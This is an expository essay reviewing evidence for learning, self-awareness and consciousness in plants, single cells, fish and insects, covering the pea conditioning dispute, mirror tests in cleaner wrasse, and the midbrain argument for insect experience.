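The experiment did not exclude the possibility that the fan disrupted the seedlings' response to the last light, so that they grew into either arm at random. The researchers found a large difference between the seedlings that had the fan and the undisturbed ones, which had all gone the same way. But random growth would also differ greatly from 100 per cent, so the result should be compared with 50 per cent. Of the 26 seedlings, 17 grew into the arm the fan predicted, and chance would produce a result at least that strong about 8 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, 11 of 18 seedlings trained during their normal daytime did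 the same. For all 44 seedlings together, the probability is about 5 per cent. This is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than the published comparison makes it seem.

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, raised this possibility and called it "fan-induced amnesia". He repeated the experiment with 203 seedlings in the four main groups, compared with 73 in the original experiments. Someone with no other part in the work scored the seedlings while he waited in another room. In the original study, the two experimenters did the scoring themselves, although the one who judged the plants had not set up that day's test.

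Markel found no significant difference between seedlings that had the fan on the last day and seedlings that did not. But the test depends on undisturbed seedlings growing towards the last light, and his showed only a slight tendency to do so, whereas all of the original ones had. He used a different variety of pea because the original was unavailable, and he had to exclude roughly 40 per cent of his plants for growing too fast or too slowly.

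Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, pointed to the weak response to light in Markel's experiment. Food reliably made Pavlov's dogs salivate, but if light does not reliably steer a pea, they argued, the plant cannot learn to treat the fan as a signal for light. In their own second experiment, seedlings trained at the wrong time of day did not reliably follow the light and did not learn either. They suspected that light had leaked between Markel's mazes, which stood close together in a small cabinet, while theirs had been about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room.

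In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Markel conceded that the weak response made learning harder to detect and that his closer spacing let in more background light. However, all the lights came on at the same time, and each seedling got most of its light from its own maze. He thought the original result was the surprising one. Experiments on how plants bend towards light usually last 3 to 24 hours and light the plant from the side. After one hour, thale cress seedlings have barely started to bend. In the original experiment, one hour of light, mostly from above, had supposedly determined which way every undisturbed pea grew many hours later, even though earlier lights had come from the other side.

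Markel's experiment was a poor test of whether peas can learn, because his plants did not respond properly to the light. But it does cast doubt on the original result, which depended on a perfect response that he could not obtain with the same training schedule and light intensity. Markel knew of no published replication in 2020, and *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* (Farkas, Király and colleagues, 2025) mentions none in its summary of the dispute. The next step would be for Markel and the original researchers to repeat the experiment together, using the original variety of pea. Markel has said he would welcome their help.

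### Tomatoes and light cycles

Farkas and colleagues looked for associations in gene activity rather than growth. They exposed tomato plants to five minutes of ultrasound, a solution that imitates drought, or both. Five or ten days later, they gave the plants only one of the two, and two days after that they measured the activity of four selected genes. They used 168 plants and sampled three for each measurement. In three of the four genes, plants that had first received both stimuli together later responded to one alone in a way the researchers took as a sign of association.

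Some of the comparison plants received only ultrasound or only drought the first time, and others received nothing the second time. These groups help separate the result from the effects of a single stress and from ordinary growth. But two stresses together may simply leave a plant more reactive to any later stress, which would be sensitisation. Animal researchers check for this with a group that gets both stimuli at separate times before the test, and this study had no such group. Ultrasound also changed gene activity by itself, so it was not a neutral signal like Pavlov's bell. The researchers treated ultrasound as the signal for two of the genes and drought as the signal for the other two, which makes it harder to say what the plant as a whole had learned. The study is good evidence that a past stress can affect a tomato's genes for days, but much weaker evidence that tomatoes connect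 one event with another.

*Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, by Peter Vishton and Paige Bartosh, reports a more surprising kind of learning. They kept *Mimosa* plants in a dark tent where lamps came on for 12 hours a day, except every third day, when they stayed off. They photographed the plants every 20 seconds and measured movement by how much the image changed. They focused on the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., when it was always dark. After about two weeks, the plants began to move more during these hours if the lamps were going to come on at 6 a.m. than if they were going to stay off.

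To test whether the plants were following a 72-hour rhythm, the researchers shortened each "day" to 20 hours. A 72-hour rhythm would soon have been out of step with the lamps, but the plants still moved more on average before the lamps came on, starting with the first short cycle. In a final phase, the length of the day varied at random from one cycle to the next. The pattern appeared when days lasted between 12 and 24 hours, and reversed when they were shorter or longer. Vishton and Bartosh suggest that the plants kept track of the number of light periods.

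If the pattern with 20-hour days is real, it rules out a fixed rhythm. But that phase had only six usable cycles, and the difference was not statistically significant in a separate analysis of the dark hours before the lamps were due to come on. The researchers had also seen the results before they chose the range of 12 to 24 hours.

A plant might also move less after two days of light than after one because something builds up in its tissues. Vishton and Bartosh reply that this would have produced the pattern from the start, whereas it was absent for the first 12 days. But the plants were growing throughout, and a larger plant might react differently to the same amount of light. A second group with light and dark days in random order would have helped to settle this, but the experiment had none. The plants also stood so close together that the researchers analysed them as one, and they acknowledge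 that a single plant could have produced the whole effect. The pattern may have nothing to do with counting, and finding out would require repeating the experiment with separate plants and a comparison group.

### Slime moulds and single cells

The case for habituation is better in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with many nuclei. In experiments by Boisseau and colleagues, described by Nishi and colleagues, slime moulds had to cross a bridge of jelly once a day to reach food. Some bridges contained quinine, a bitter substance that slime moulds avoid. At first the quinine slowed them, but over several days they crossed faster. After two days on plain bridges, they were slow on quinine again. Each of the three series of crossings used between 68 and 100 slime moulds.

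Tiredness can't explain this, because a tired slime mould would get slower. The slime moulds hadn't become faster in general either, since earlier crossings of quinine didn't change their speed on plain bridges. It is harder to rule out that the quinine dulled whatever detects it, and that this effect took a day or two to wear off.

Nishi and colleagues then built a mathematical model to find out how little a cell would need in order to behave like this. A slime mould moves forward because pressure inside it pushes fluid from back to front. In the model, its speed is

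*v* = γ(*r* − *f*),

where *r* is the pressure at the rear, *f* is the pressure at the front and γ is a constant. Each pressure depends on the local concentration of a chemical that makes the cell contract. The pressures change according to

d*f*/d*t* = *k*(*r* − *f*) + *F*(*f*)

d*r*/d*t* = *sk*(*f* − *r*) + *R*(*r*).

The first term in each equation describes the chemical spreading between the two ends, with *k* setting the rate and *s* adjusting for the ends' different volumes. *F* and *R* describe how the cell makes the chemical and breaks it down. Quinine changes only *F*. This raises the pressure at the front, which pushes back against the flow and slows the cell. The chemical then spreads to the rear. Each day starts with the front and rear pressures left from the day before, which are the model's only memory.

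With suitable constants, the model reproduces the faster crossings, the recovery and the unchanged speed on plain bridges, with a typical error of about 54 minutes. The researchers chose those constants to fit the same experiments, so the match is not a successful prediction, and nobody has shown that slime moulds work this way. But the model does show that a cell could habituate using only a chemical that spreads slowly from one end to the other.

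Habituation is also well established in *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism about a millimetre long. It contracts when jolted but stops after repeated jolts. The response recovers after a rest but then fades faster than the first time, an effect that *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* examines in detail. Fatigue alone would not explain this, because a fully rested cell should tire no faster than before.

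UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) attributes *Stentor*'s learning to molecular machinery like that in human neurons, but the resemblance has limits. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that the cells habituated faster when given drugs that block protein production, contrary to the effect of such drugs in animals.

Bacteria can also carry traces of their past. The News International's *Bacteria can remember without brain, new study finds* (2026) describes a study in which *E. coli* from an environment that alternated between plentiful and scarce food adapted to new food much faster than *E. coli* from a stable one, even though their immediate conditions were identical. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* reports that these memories can last across generations. This counts as learning if learning includes any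 useful after-effect of the past, but it does not show that a bacterium can connect one event with another.

Scientists have disputed whether any single cell can do that since the 1950s, when the psychologist Beatrice Gelber experimented with *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled pond organism. She repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria, which paramecia eat, into their dish. Later they gathered around the wire even when it was clean, and Gelber concluded that they had learned to associate it with food. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water could have attracted them. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* argues that biologists dismissed her too quickly and that the criticisms are open to reinterpretation. The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman, who co-wrote the paper, told The Scientist, in *Can single cells learn*, that "the criticism stuck" because people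 already assumed that single cells could not learn. Even if he is right about why people believed the critics, Gelber's paramecia may not have learned.

*Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* (Money, 2026) mentions amoebae that researchers conditioned to find food by its position in an electric field. Gershman and colleagues reported associative learning in *Stentor* the same year. Gershman told Refractor that the result surprised him because nobody had found such learning in *Stentor* before and the evidence from other single cells was controversial. If other laboratories replicate the result, it will be hard to argue that conditioning requires neurons.

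Confirmed learning would still leave the question of experience open. Money quotes the biologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, who observed that if an amoeba were as large as a dog, people would credit it with pleasure, pain and hunger on the same grounds. This might be a reason to credit the amoeba with feelings, or to doubt that such behaviour is enough to establish them in a dog. Markel hoped that somebody would confirm learning in peas, and thought it would raise interesting questions about the mind. But in his reply to Gagliano and colleagues he cited Nagel's paper on bats and noted that learning does not imply phenomenal consciousness. The positive results do not imply it either, since a severed spinal cord can produce results of the same kinds.

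## Does being conscious require being aware of oneself?

Some philosophers think an organism has experiences only if it is aware of its own mental states. On their view, a bee feels pain only if it is in some way aware of being in pain. Whether a bee could meet this condition depends on which kind of self-awareness they mean, because the term covers everything from recognising one's own tissue to telling the story of one's life.

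### From chemical recognition to a life story

Every organism treats what is inside its boundary differently from what is outside. An immune system attacks foreign cells and mostly spares the body's own. Roots can make a similar distinction. In a 2004 experiment by Michal Gruntman and Ariel Novoplansky, buffalo grass grew fewer and shorter roots next to other roots of the same plant than next to a different plant's. After the researchers separated genetically identical cuttings from one plant, the cuttings gradually came to respond to each other as they would to unrelated plants. Some plants also respond differently to relatives. Susan Dudley and Amanda File reported in 2007 that sea rocket, a beach plant, put more growth into its roots when it shared a pot with unrelated plants than with siblings.

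Some botanists have taken the signals plants exchange as evidence of conscious self-recognition. Mallatt and colleagues reply that all living things distinguish self from non-self in an elementary way, so by this argument every bacterium would be conscious. They seem right that the distinction alone is not enough to show consciousness. A root could grow more slowly wherever it meets a chemical its own plant releases, without anything in the plant representing the plant as a whole.

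Animals that move around must also distinguish changes caused by their own movement from changes in the world. When a bee turns 30 degrees to the left, its whole view slides 30 degrees to the right, as if the world had moved. Brains use a copy of the command to move, called an efference copy, to predict how the movement will affect the senses. If the view slides 35 degrees instead of the predicted 30, something outside must account for the other 5. If you gently press the side of one eye through the lid, the scene jumps because your finger moves the eye without any command to the eye muscles, so there is no prediction.

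Chittka, Skeels and colleagues suggest in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025) that animals have needed to distinguish the effects of their own movements from changes in the world ever since they began to move about. But people cancel the effects of their own eye movements all day without noticing, so this does not seem to require self-awareness.

An animal may also take account of its own body as an object. Bumblebees of the same species vary a lot in size, so a gap that suits one bee may be too narrow for another. In *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020) found that larger bees avoided small openings that smaller bees accepted, and spent more effort inspecting a narrow gap before going through. Bees turned and flew sideways to get through tight gaps. The Combes Lab, which took part in the work, reports that the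 angle closely matched the bee's wingspan relative to the gap.

The bee must have some information about its size, but this could be as simple as a stored value. *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion* explains that fruit flies acquire such a value after they hatch. Flies raised with nothing to look at try to climb across gaps far too wide for them, while flies raised in well-lit, varied surroundings attempt only the gaps that suit their size. They learn their size from how the edges of things shift across their eyes as they walk, and don't need to have crossed a gap before. This process doesn't obviously require the fly to have any feeling of being a certain size.

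Social self-awareness is awareness of oneself as others perceive one, or as a member of a group. One possible case is Suma, an orangutan at a German zoo, who put lettuce leaves on her head while staring into a mirror. De Waal (2019) mentions her in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* when he asks whether animals care how they look to others. She might have cared about that, or she might just have liked what she saw. Narrative self-awareness is awareness of oneself as a character in the stories one tells. It has no clear non-human case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals suggests that it may be uniquely human.

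### Do honeybees know when they are unsure?

Awareness of one's own mental states is harder to test than awareness of one's body. Researchers often look for metacognition by giving an animal the chance to decline a question. In 2013, Clint Perry and Andrew Barron gave honeybees visual problems of varying difficulty, with sugar for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a mistake. The bees could also leave without choosing, and they did so more often when the problem was hard, which raised their success rate. They did the same in a new task. Perhaps they were registering how unsure they were.

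But the bees might only have learned which problems tended to end badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bee gains 1 point for sugar and loses 2 for quinine. If it gets 90 per cent of the easy problems right, it gains an average of 0.7 points per attempt (0.9 − 0.2). If it gets 55 per cent of the hard ones right, it loses an average of 0.35 points per attempt (0.55 − 0.9). Leaving scores 0, so the bee should attempt the easy problems and leave the hard ones. It could learn to do this the same way it learns which flowers to skip, and its success rate would rise.

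Chittka and colleagues accept that a series of learned associations could explain the result. The new task is a little harder to explain this way, although a bee might follow a general rule of leaving whenever neither option attracts it strongly.

A better test keeps the problem equally hard and compares trials in which the animal remembers the answer well with trials in which it remembers it badly. Robert Hampton did this with rhesus monkeys in 2001. The monkeys did better on memory tests they had chosen to take than on tests he made them take, so their choices probably reflected the state of their memory. Chittka and colleagues would like to see insects given tests closer to those used for mammals.

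Even if a bee monitored its own certainty, it might not feel unsure. Brown, Lau and LeDoux, in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, mention claims that people can judge how well they did on stimuli they did not consciously see. A brain might estimate the reliability of its own signals much as it estimates a distance, without any experience of doubt.

### How the mirror test works

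The best-known test of self-awareness uses a mirror and a spot of colour.

1. Experimenters give the animal a mirror, usually for days or weeks. At first the animal tends to treat its reflection as another animal, and may attack it. Later it makes odd, repetitive movements, as if checking whether the reflection does the same. Finally it may use the mirror to inspect parts of its body that it can't otherwise see.
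2. The experimenters put a coloured mark somewhere that the animal can see only in the mirror. They also test it with a transparent mark, in case it reacts to the feel of the mark and not the sight of it.
3. They watch the animal with and without the mirror. It passes if it touches the coloured mark, or tries to remove it, only when it has the mirror.

The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the first version of the mirror test in 1970. He gave chimpanzees ten days with a mirror, then anaesthetised them and put red dye above one eyebrow and on the opposite ear. When they saw themselves in the mirror again, they touched the marks. Two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror did not inspect their marks, and macaques failed the test even after long exposure to mirrors.

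A critic suggested that the anaesthetic might explain the touching, but chimpanzees also examine themselves when nobody has marked them. De Waal describes them using his sunglasses as a mirror, opening their mouths wide and feeling their teeth with a finger. He worked with monkeys for years and never saw one do anything similar.

### The cleaner wrasse

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In 2019, Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported in *If a fish can pass the mark test* that the wrasse could pass the test. They chose it because it is good at seeing small spots on skin and has a reason to remove them. They injected a brown, parasite-like mark under the skin of the throat. After swimming up to a mirror, three of the four fish scraped their throats against a surface in the tank. A wrasse that mistook its reflection for a fish in need of cleaning should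 have bitten the mirror instead.

De Waal was not convinced. Many fish scrape themselves, and the wrasse might have been reacting to what looked like another fish with a parasite. He also suspected that the injection irritated the skin. Macaques that fail the ordinary test still use a mirror to groom around a surgical implant in the head, so feeling something while seeing it may help an animal connect the reflection with its own body. He concluded that wrasse were more like monkeys than apes.

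In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) tried to answer these objections with more fish and more controls.

| What the fish had | Number of fish | Throat scraping |
|---|---|---|
| A brown mark and a mirror | 14 | All 14 |
| A brown mark and no mirror | 14 | None |
| A blue or green mark and a mirror | 6 | None |
| A mark injected more deeply, with and without a mirror | 6 | About equally often in both conditions |
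| A brown mark and their first ever mirror | 9 | 5 of the 9, but less often |
| A brown mark and a view of another marked fish through glass | 6 | None |

The deeper injections suggest that a fish with an itchy throat scrapes it whether or not there is a mirror, so the ordinary marks probably did not itch much. The last row counts against the idea that the fish were reacting to a parasite on another fish, since each fish was marked and could see a mark on its neighbour.

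The fish that had never seen a mirror are more of a problem. Gallup and James Anderson had argued that such animals should not pass the mirror test, because they have had no chance to work out whose reflection they are seeing. Yet five of the nine fish scraped their throats within two hours, and Kohda and colleagues expected sceptics to cite this as a reason to doubt their findings.

In a later study, *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, the same group (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) used a similar result as evidence for self-awareness. They marked nine fish before showing them a mirror for the first time. Seven attacked the reflection, and all nine then made movements that looked like checks on whether the reflection copied them. Six scraped their throats within two hours, the quickest after about half an hour. Sogawa and colleagues think this is too fast for learning,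 so the fish must already have had a sense of self. But half an hour in front of a mirror gives a fish constant practice at matching its movements to the reflection, so it might still have learned.

Photographs provide better evidence because they don't move. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* reports that wrasse that had never seen a mirror attacked pictures of both themselves and strangers. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, all ten fish passed the mark test, and afterwards they were much less aggressive towards their own picture. They also left alone a picture of their own face on a stranger's body, but attacked one of a stranger's face on their own body.

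*On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) describes a further test, in which researchers showed unmarked fish a photograph with a brown mark painted on the throat. The fish scraped their own throats only if the photograph was of themselves and they had previously seen a mirror. Getting used to a familiar face would not explain this result. There was nothing on their throats to feel, so they seem to have connected the face in the picture with their own body. However, all of these experiments come from Kohda's group, and Gallup and Anderson had asked for replication, ideally by other laboratories.

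### Ants, wasps and whales

In 2015, Marie-Claire and Roger Cammaerts reported that *Myrmica* ants cleaned a blue dot off the front of their heads when they had a mirror. Chittka and colleagues find this hard to interpret because the experiment lacked suitable controls. The ants might have been reacting to the paint itself, and many ants recognise each other by smell. Paper wasps are more promising subjects because some species recognise each other by their faces. Wasps with a visible mark touched the mirror more than wasps with a transparent one, but they did not groom the mark. They may have thought they were looking at an unfamiliar wasp.

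The evidence for beluga whales is similarly thin. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when researchers at the New York Aquarium gave four belugas a mirror in 2001. Two of the whales took an interest in it, blowing bubbles in front of it, biting the bubbles and doing barrel rolls. Natasha, one of the two, passed one of the 13 mark tests that the researchers analysed, and the other passed none.

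A beluga cannot touch a mark behind its ear, so the researchers counted a pass if the whale turned the mark towards the mirror. In the test she passed, Natasha turned that spot towards the mirror for 85 per cent of her time there, compared with 35 per cent before the trainers marked her that day. She never turned a transparent mark towards it. Her ten later failures mean little, since she didn't go to the mirror after the trainers marked her, but one pass by one whale is still weak evidence about belugas in general.

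### What passing and failing show

The same wrasse that ignored blue and green marks scraped at brown ones. If the researchers had used only blue and green, they would have concluded that these fish could not recognise themselves. An animal can fail the mirror test because it doesn't care about the mark, or because it avoids looking. Gorillas, for example, usually avoid staring at each other's faces, and most failed the early tests. Koko, a gorilla raised by humans, passed.

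Even among chimpanzees, only about 40 per cent of those tested have passed the mirror test. It would be strange to conclude that the other 60 per cent lack a capacity that their relatives have. Other species depend on different senses. Dogs, for example, take little interest in mirrors, but they sniff a sample of their own urine for longer when somebody has added a new smell to it.

Some animals that fail the mirror test still understand a good deal about mirrors. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary suspect that an animal that can use a mirror to find things has already recognised itself. They admit that marmosets don't fit this view well. Marmosets used a mirror to find hidden food, but when researchers put chocolate on their heads, they tried to eat it off the reflection. Bradford (2026) reports in *Crabs can't hide from an octopus with a mirror* that octopuses can work out where something is from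 its reflection alone, but this does not show that they would recognise themselves in a mirror.

Researchers disagree more about what passing the mirror test shows. The psychologist Alain Morin distinguishes public self-awareness, which concerns one's visible appearance and behaviour, from private self-awareness, which concerns one's own emotions, perceptions and goals. He thinks an animal could pass just by matching the movements it feels itself making with the movements it sees. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary reply that their fish recognised themselves in photographs, where nothing moves, so the fish must have a mental image of themselves, which they regard as private self-awareness.

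The photographs seem to rule out simple matching of movements. But a face is part of an animal's visible appearance, which Morin classes as public. A wrasse could remember what its face looks like without being aware that it is frightened or hungry. Gallup held that animals that recognise themselves can also think about other minds and about death. Kohda and colleagues reject this inference, and nothing in their experiments supports it.

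The mirror test is an even poorer guide to whether an animal has experiences. Children usually pass it between about 18 months and two years, and hardly anyone thinks that a one-year-old feels nothing. De Waal would rather use many kinds of test to rank animals by how much they understand about themselves than divide them into those that pass and those that don't. For example, a monkey that judges whether a branch will hold its weight already knows something about itself.

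### Higher-order and first-order theories

An animal's failure to recognise itself in a mirror would matter much more if experience depended on some kind of self-awareness. When a dog sees a ball, its brain has a first-order representation, which is about the ball. It may also have a higher-order representation, which is about the dog's own seeing. According to first-order theories, the dog can consciously see the ball without the higher-order representation, provided that its brain processes the first-order one in the right way. Recurrent processing theory and global workspace theory are both first-order theories, but they differ on what kind of processing is required. According to higher-order theories, the dog consciously sees the ball only if it also represents itself as seeing it.

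The usual argument for a higher-order theory starts from the transitivity principle: if you are in no way aware of being in a mental state, there is nothing it is like for you to be in it. People with blindsight seem to be an example, since they are not aware of seeing the things they point to and mostly deny having any experience of them.

First-order theorists can explain the same case by saying that the visual information doesn't reach the right parts of the brain or isn't processed in the right way. They also question the principle. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that an experience is conscious because it makes us aware of other things, not because we are aware of it. Someone looking at two crowded bookshelves might see every book on both without realising that one shelf has an extra book. Her experiences of the shelves differ, but she is not aware of the difference. A higher-order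 theorist will answer that she is at least aware of seeing the shelves, so the example does not refute the principle, though it does suggest that experiences have features we are unaware of.

Brain research has not settled the question. Brown and colleagues point to experiments in which people's awareness of a stimulus matched activity in areas for high-level cognition more closely than activity in early sensory areas. Magnetic stimulation of the high-level areas could also change what people said about their experience. But Brown and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence also fits global workspace theory.

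### Babies and animals

The most familiar objection to higher-order theories concerns creatures that seem unable to think about their own minds:

1. Newborn babies can feel pain.
2. Newborn babies cannot represent themselves as being in pain.
3. If higher-order theories are true, nothing can feel pain without representing itself as being in pain.
4. Therefore, higher-order theories are false.

The argument is weaker for bees than for babies. Few people would give up the first premise, that babies feel pain, but whether bees feel pain is the question in dispute, so a higher-order theorist could deny that they do.

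Higher-order theorists mostly deny the second premise in the case of babies. Brown and colleagues say that critics exaggerate how much thought the theory requires. A baby might be born with a simple concept of pain, and some versions of the theory don't require even that. On one version, the brain only has to mark a signal as perception rather than imagination or noise. The higher-order representation also need not be conscious, so a baby could be in pain without introspecting.

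Critics also object that we experience too much at once to have a separate thought about each detail. Some higher-order theorists reply that a few thoughts could cover many details by comparing them, as in the thought that one patch is bluer than another.

These replies make the theory more plausible for babies, but they also change what it implies about animals. If marking a signal as genuine is enough, a bee's brain might do that, and the bee wouldn't need to recognize itself in a mirror or have a life story. An efference copy would still not be enough, because it represents a movement, not a perception. If the theory instead requires a proper concept of pain, bees probably don't qualify, but it is again doubtful that newborn babies do. Brown and colleagues regard it as an open question which animals are conscious on their theory.

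It is also not obvious why a brain that can represent a wound without feeling anything should start to feel something when it represents that representation. First-order theorists face much the same question about broadcasting a signal or sending it back and forth, so this is not a reason to prefer their theories.

### Three levels of consciousness

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who studies fear and wrote the paper with Brown and Lau, uses three levels of consciousness from the memory researcher Endel Tulving. A dog arriving at the vet's with only anoetic ("non-knowing") consciousness might feel uneasy without knowing what about. With noetic ("knowing") consciousness, it would recognise the place and know that unpleasant things happen there. With autonoetic ("self-knowing") consciousness, it would remember the injection it had there last spring as something that happened to *it*, and might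 imagine having another.

Brown and colleagues suggest that perhaps only humans have autonoetic consciousness. Some other animals, especially other primates, may have the noetic kind, while others may have only more primitive forms, such as awareness of the state of their bodies.

One of Tulving's patients, K.C., lost the highest level of consciousness but kept much of the rest. After a motorcycle accident, he could state many facts about his life but could not recall a single event from it or imagine what he might do the next day. He could still hold a conversation and describe what was in front of him. If we believe him, experience does not require the ability to recall events from one's own past, so an animal's lack of this ability is no reason to think that it feels nothing.

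The anoetic level is hard to reconcile with a higher-order theory. Brown and colleagues say that primitive awareness of the body involves no higher-order representation. If there is something it is like to have this awareness, their theory is wrong, because an animal can have an experience without representing its own mental state. If there isn't, an animal with only anoetic consciousness is not phenomenally conscious. Saying that a fish has anoetic consciousness therefore leaves open whether it feels anything.

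### Does every experience include a sense of self?

Some people who have no particular theory of consciousness also think that anything that has experiences must be aware of itself. Animal Ethics' *Consciousness and self-consciousness* describes their argument, which is that every experience comes with an awareness that it is one's own.

The claim that consciousness requires self-awareness could just mean that every experience belongs to somebody. That seems true, since it is hard to imagine a pain that nobody feels. But belonging to somebody does not make an experience a kind of self-awareness, because every sneeze belongs to somebody too, and sneezing is not a kind of self-awareness.

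The argument depends on the stronger claim that the person having the experience is aware of it *as* their own. Some people with schizophrenia seem to be counterexamples, because they report thoughts that they insist are somebody else's. A defender can reply that these people still find the thoughts in their own minds, which is partly why the thoughts are so disturbing. Perhaps some faint sense of ownership always remains, but if it can survive someone's sincere denial that a thought is theirs, it is hard to say how it differs from simply having the thought.

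A better version of the argument appeals to perspective. An animal that sees a branch as close by and on the left sees it as close to itself and on its own left. The psychologist James Gibson held that perceiving and acting always involve an implicit sense of one's own body in its surroundings. Barron and Colin Klein start from a similar idea in arguing that insects have a subjective point of view. If a bee has visual experiences, they presumably also present things in relation to its own body.

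Some experiences may not be from a spatial perspective. A bad mood, for example, does not seem to be on anyone's left. Having a perspective is also not the same as being aware of the one who has it, just as a photograph can show a street from a particular spot without showing the camera.

Even if some version of the argument succeeds, it cannot show that an animal that fails the mirror test feels nothing. The sense of self that supposedly comes with every experience is far simpler than the ability to recognise one's own face, so an animal could have that sense and still fail the test.

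## Are crabs and insects conscious?

Crabs and insects are conscious in several senses of the word. They sleep and wake, detect what is around them and learn from what happens to them, and some bees can solve new problems. The debate about whether arthropods (insects, crustaceans, spiders and their relatives) are conscious is mostly about whether they have experiences, and whether any of those experiences feel good or bad.

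Researchers disagree widely about whether crabs and insects are conscious. *Insect Consciousness* notes that some papers treat the question as resolved, while others say we know nothing about it. The paper sets aside self-awareness and knowledge of objects, and argues that scientists will need a clear measure of experience itself before they can answer the question.

### The midbrain argument

In 2016, the neurobiologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that insects have experiences because of how their brains are organised. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, summarise the argument. By "subjective experience" they mean phenomenal consciousness. Their reasoning is roughly:

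1. Humans have the capacity for experience because of the midbrain and the structures around it, not because of the cortex.
2. Those structures provide this capacity by building a single model of the animal in its surroundings, weighted by what the animal needs.
3. The insect brain builds the same kind of model.
4. Therefore, insects have the capacity for experience.

The first premise comes from Merker. Damage to the cortex can change what a person experiences, but Klein and Barron say that the capacity to experience anything does not reliably depend on any one part of the cortex. That capacity is sensitive to midbrain damage. Many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex, and people regain consciousness after anaesthesia or a coma as the regions below the cortex become active again.

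A thirsty rat running towards a puddle as a shadow passes overhead shows how the model works. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the rat's midbrain, receives sights, sounds and touches arranged by location. It also receives information about how the eyes and body are moving, so it can distinguish the shadow's movement from the apparent movement caused by the rat's own running. The hypothalamus detects that the rat needs water. Other structures add what the rat has learned about puddles and shadows, and possible actions such as drinking and hiding compete until one controls the body. Merker thinks this gives the rat a unified perspective on the world, which makes experience possible.

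Klein and Barron find a counterpart for each of these jobs in the insect brain.

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal among the things around it | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Registering what the body needs | Hypothalamus and nearby structures | Small clusters of neurons that adjust activity elsewhere in the brain |
| Using past experience | Several structures in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
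| Choosing between competing actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, where signals from the other regions meet |

Merker had excluded insects in 2007, relying on an older account in which an insect's head gathers information but each body segment controls its own movements. Klein and Barron reply that a small injury near the central complex can leave an insect unable to start any action of its own, which would be strange if the segments controlled movement. In *Insects join the consciousness fray*, Merker (2016) agreed that their review helps to correct the older account.

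Insect brains are also tiny. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, compared with 68 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a human. Klein and Barron argue that the number of neurons matters only if it limits how they are organised. The human nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, is bigger than a bee's whole brain, but a bee does a similar job with a few widely branching neurons.

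Their criterion still excludes many animals. A box jellyfish hunts with well-developed eyes, but each sense organ steers its own part of the body and nothing brings the information together. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has a centralised nervous system and can learn, but it has no sense of where things are. When hungry, it wanders at random, whereas a bee flies back to where it last found food. Because the criterion excludes the roundworm, the argument does not imply that every animal with a central nervous system has experiences, though critics have suggested that it does.

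Klein and Barron do not infer that insects are self-aware. The model represents the insect's body, among other things, but need not represent its experiences. In humans, reflecting on one's experience depends on the cortex as well as the midbrain, and they find nothing in insects that requires such reflection. If they are right, a bee can consciously see a flower without being aware that it is seeing one. Higher-order theorists would deny this, and Klein and Barron acknowledge that their starting point is contentious.

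### Could a bee do all this and feel nothing?

The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson has asked whether bees might be "natural zombies", animals that do everything Klein and Barron describe without feeling anything. In *Insect consciousness*, Klein and Barron (2016) reply that imagining such a bee proves little, and that scientific progress will show where arguments like this go wrong.

Klein and Barron suspect that some critics are also relying on Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule that we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a "higher" mental process if a "lower" one will do. But using the rule here assumes that experience is a higher process, and Klein and Barron think that experience is ancient and widespread. Morgan also came to allow higher explanations where there was independent evidence for them, and Klein and Barron believe they have provided such evidence.

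They are right that sceptics can't assume experience is an advanced achievement. But they still have to show that this kind of processing is enough for experience, and evidence from brain damage can't easily do that. The cortex might produce the experiences while the midbrain keeps it running, in which case damage to the midbrain would stop experience in the way that cutting a radio's power stops the music.

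Brian Key, a neuroscientist and one of their most persistent critics, thinks this is what happens. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, he and his colleagues argue that the consensus in neuroscience is that humans need a cortex to have experiences. They say Merker's view came from observations of rats that had lost the cortex and children with hydranencephaly, whose behaviour need not be a sign of experience. They also cite the effects of removing the superior colliculus.

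Blindsight is a problem for Merker too, but Klein and Barron answer it by distinguishing the capacity for experience from its contents. Losing the visual cortex may remove the visual contents of experience but leave the capacity intact. The evidence from anaesthesia is harder to interpret. Långsjö and colleagues concluded from a 2012 brain-scanning study that "only minimal cortical activity is necessary" for consciousness to begin to return. Klein and Barron emphasise how little cortical activity was needed, but a critic can just as fairly emphasise that some was.

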